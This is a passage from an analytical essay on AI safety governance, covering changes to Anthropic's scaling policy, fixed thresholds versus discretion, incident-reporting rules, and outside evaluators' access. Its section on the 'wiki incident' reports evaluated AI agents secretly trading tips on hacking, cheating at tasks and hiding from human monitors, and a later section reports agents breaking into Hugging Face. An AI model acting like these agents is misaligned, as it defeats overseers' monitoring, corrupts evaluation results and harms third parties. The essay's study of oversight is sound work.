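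The same conflict can arise between a company and its staff. Magee's 1976 study of investigation rules raised the possibility that a manager judged on results would prefer a simpler rule. The more elaborate rules in his simulation saved little, so a manager might reasonably decide not to gather the data they required. For the coding agent, a release team judged on keeping the product running would prefer a trigger of 12 to a trigger of 9, because 12 gives a false alarm about once in 21 years and 9 gives one almost every year.

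The EU code partly addresses this by dividing the work. For example, a company can comply by giving a board committee oversight and having an executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor how the company manages risk. Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic's argument relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. These checks are useful, but the chief executive is still responsible for both judging the risk and bringing in revenue.

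### Fixing a threshold in advance

One remedy is to take the decision away from the people who will be under pressure. If the company writes "investigate at 9" before release, nobody has to argue about whether to investigate a week with 9. But the number may be wrong, and then someone has to change it.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. One round finished three days late, and the next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that the delay allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The company also dropped a required sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of capability. It admitted that some of its tests weren't designed to establish that buffer and that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence.

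These explanations are plausible, and a three-day delay did no obvious harm. But outsiders have trouble telling whether the company changed a number because it was wrong or because it had become inconvenient, especially when the company had already missed it.

A larger commitment changed as well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and the strictest measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it also means the promise held only until competition made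 keeping it a disadvantage. Four more versions of the policy followed by July.

Even a numerical threshold can require a lot of judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and part of the test is whether the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation, a doubled rate would fit two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

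In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stayed level. On 10 November it declared in a filing with US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

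Anthropic declared the threshold met even though the July wording had made it harder to meet, so the change doesn't look like an attempt to avoid meeting it. The episode is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter with a number.

### Leaving it to judgement

Discretion lets a company act on a worry that no threshold covers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The aim, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That concern would have been hard to define as a threshold in advance. In April, Anthropic had added to its policy that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate.

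However, a company that can pause at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The requirement matters because a willing developer may become less willing when a competitor releases something better.

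For the coding agent, it seems sensible to fix the trigger for an investigation and leave more room for judgement afterwards. Someone would investigate at 9 destructive actions, whatever the release team thinks of that week's results. If the estimated rate passes 4 per 100,000, the company would reopen the premise unless a named person outside the release team explains in writing why the conclusion still holds. The company could revise either number, but the new one should apply only from the next release, so that nobody can change a limit to excuse a result they have already seen. This arrangement is a suggestion and doesn't come from any of the rules above. It also wouldn't catch a failure that nobody had thought to count.

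### The wiki incident

For about two months in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a German programming wiki as a private message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents swapped advice on hacking, cheating at their tasks and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to find a backup page.

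The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed what had happened. Nolan reports their count as more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports it as roughly 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A control chart of its edits would have raised an alarm almost at once, but OpenAI had no reason to chart edits to a wiki it didn't run.

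The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the episode publicly only in September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters quoted unnamed employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI said that it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. It added, in a statement that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes, that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. But OpenAI had already signed one standard. The EU code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

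| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit these categories cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but didn't say when. The public wouldn't have seen the report, because such reports go to regulators.

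American law has a similar gap. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. The closest category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

All of these categories are about reporting harm or danger. The EU code seems to do better at addressing whether a safety case still holds. If agents can pass one another tips for cheating on OpenAI's evaluations, the scores from those evaluations are less reliable, even if nobody was hurt. This is an undermining defeater, in the terms introduced earlier, and it matches the code's example of developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. So if OpenAI had relied on the affected scores for a model on the European market, the wiki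 incident might have required it to update that model's report, even if it didn't have to report the incident itself.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. The framework covers which cases OpenAI will report, how it handles disclosure and what each report will contain. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes it as a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

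A category as broad as "unexpected or concerning" can cover an event like the wiki incident, which makes it better than a list of harms. The framework is voluntary, though, so OpenAI still decides what counts as concerning. Disclosing an event also doesn't reopen the safety case. The coding agent's company could honestly report the agent's 9 destructive actions without anyone checking whether the rate had passed its limit.

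### What outsiders can see and publish

Developers may have a reason to judge their own products leniently, so outsiders could check their judgement. How much outsiders can check depends on their terms of access.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The investigators had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, objected more generally that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and must weigh how hard they can push without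 losing it.

Both companies have since agreed to longer arrangements, which Anthropic describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares them with the access the EU code requires.

| Who | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Their own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
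| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | What falls within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Independent evaluators under the EU code | The most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and their written reasoning where available | Their findings; the developer can normally delay them by no more than 30 business days |

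Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. Evaluators under the EU code have strong rights to publish and are entitled to access the model, but not records of how people use it. They could test whether the coding agent can wipe a database, but they couldn't check the weekly count to tell whether the company had ignored an alarm.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already provides some evidence of how such a review works. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models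 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That partial disagreement is mildly reassuring about METR's independence, though a conclusion that the risks were high would have been a harder test of it. The review also concerns AI that speeds up research, while behaviour in deployment is more relevant to the report's separate section on misalignment. In that section Anthropic argues, for instance, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

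Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, which would add a further layer of checking. The agreement sets deadlines for an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say what the auditors will check, how much they will see or what they will be free to publish.

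Auditors would have an easier job if developers fixed some triggers in advance. If the rule is to investigate when the weekly count reaches 9, an auditor needs only the weekly counts, the dates of the investigations and a note of what each one found. The company can share these without revealing how it trains its models. To check whether something has "materially undermined" a justification, the auditor has to understand the whole argument and may disagree with the company about it. With either kind of rule, the auditor should also plant some test cases in the traffic, because a company could follow its rule perfectly even if its monitors miss half of the destructive actions.
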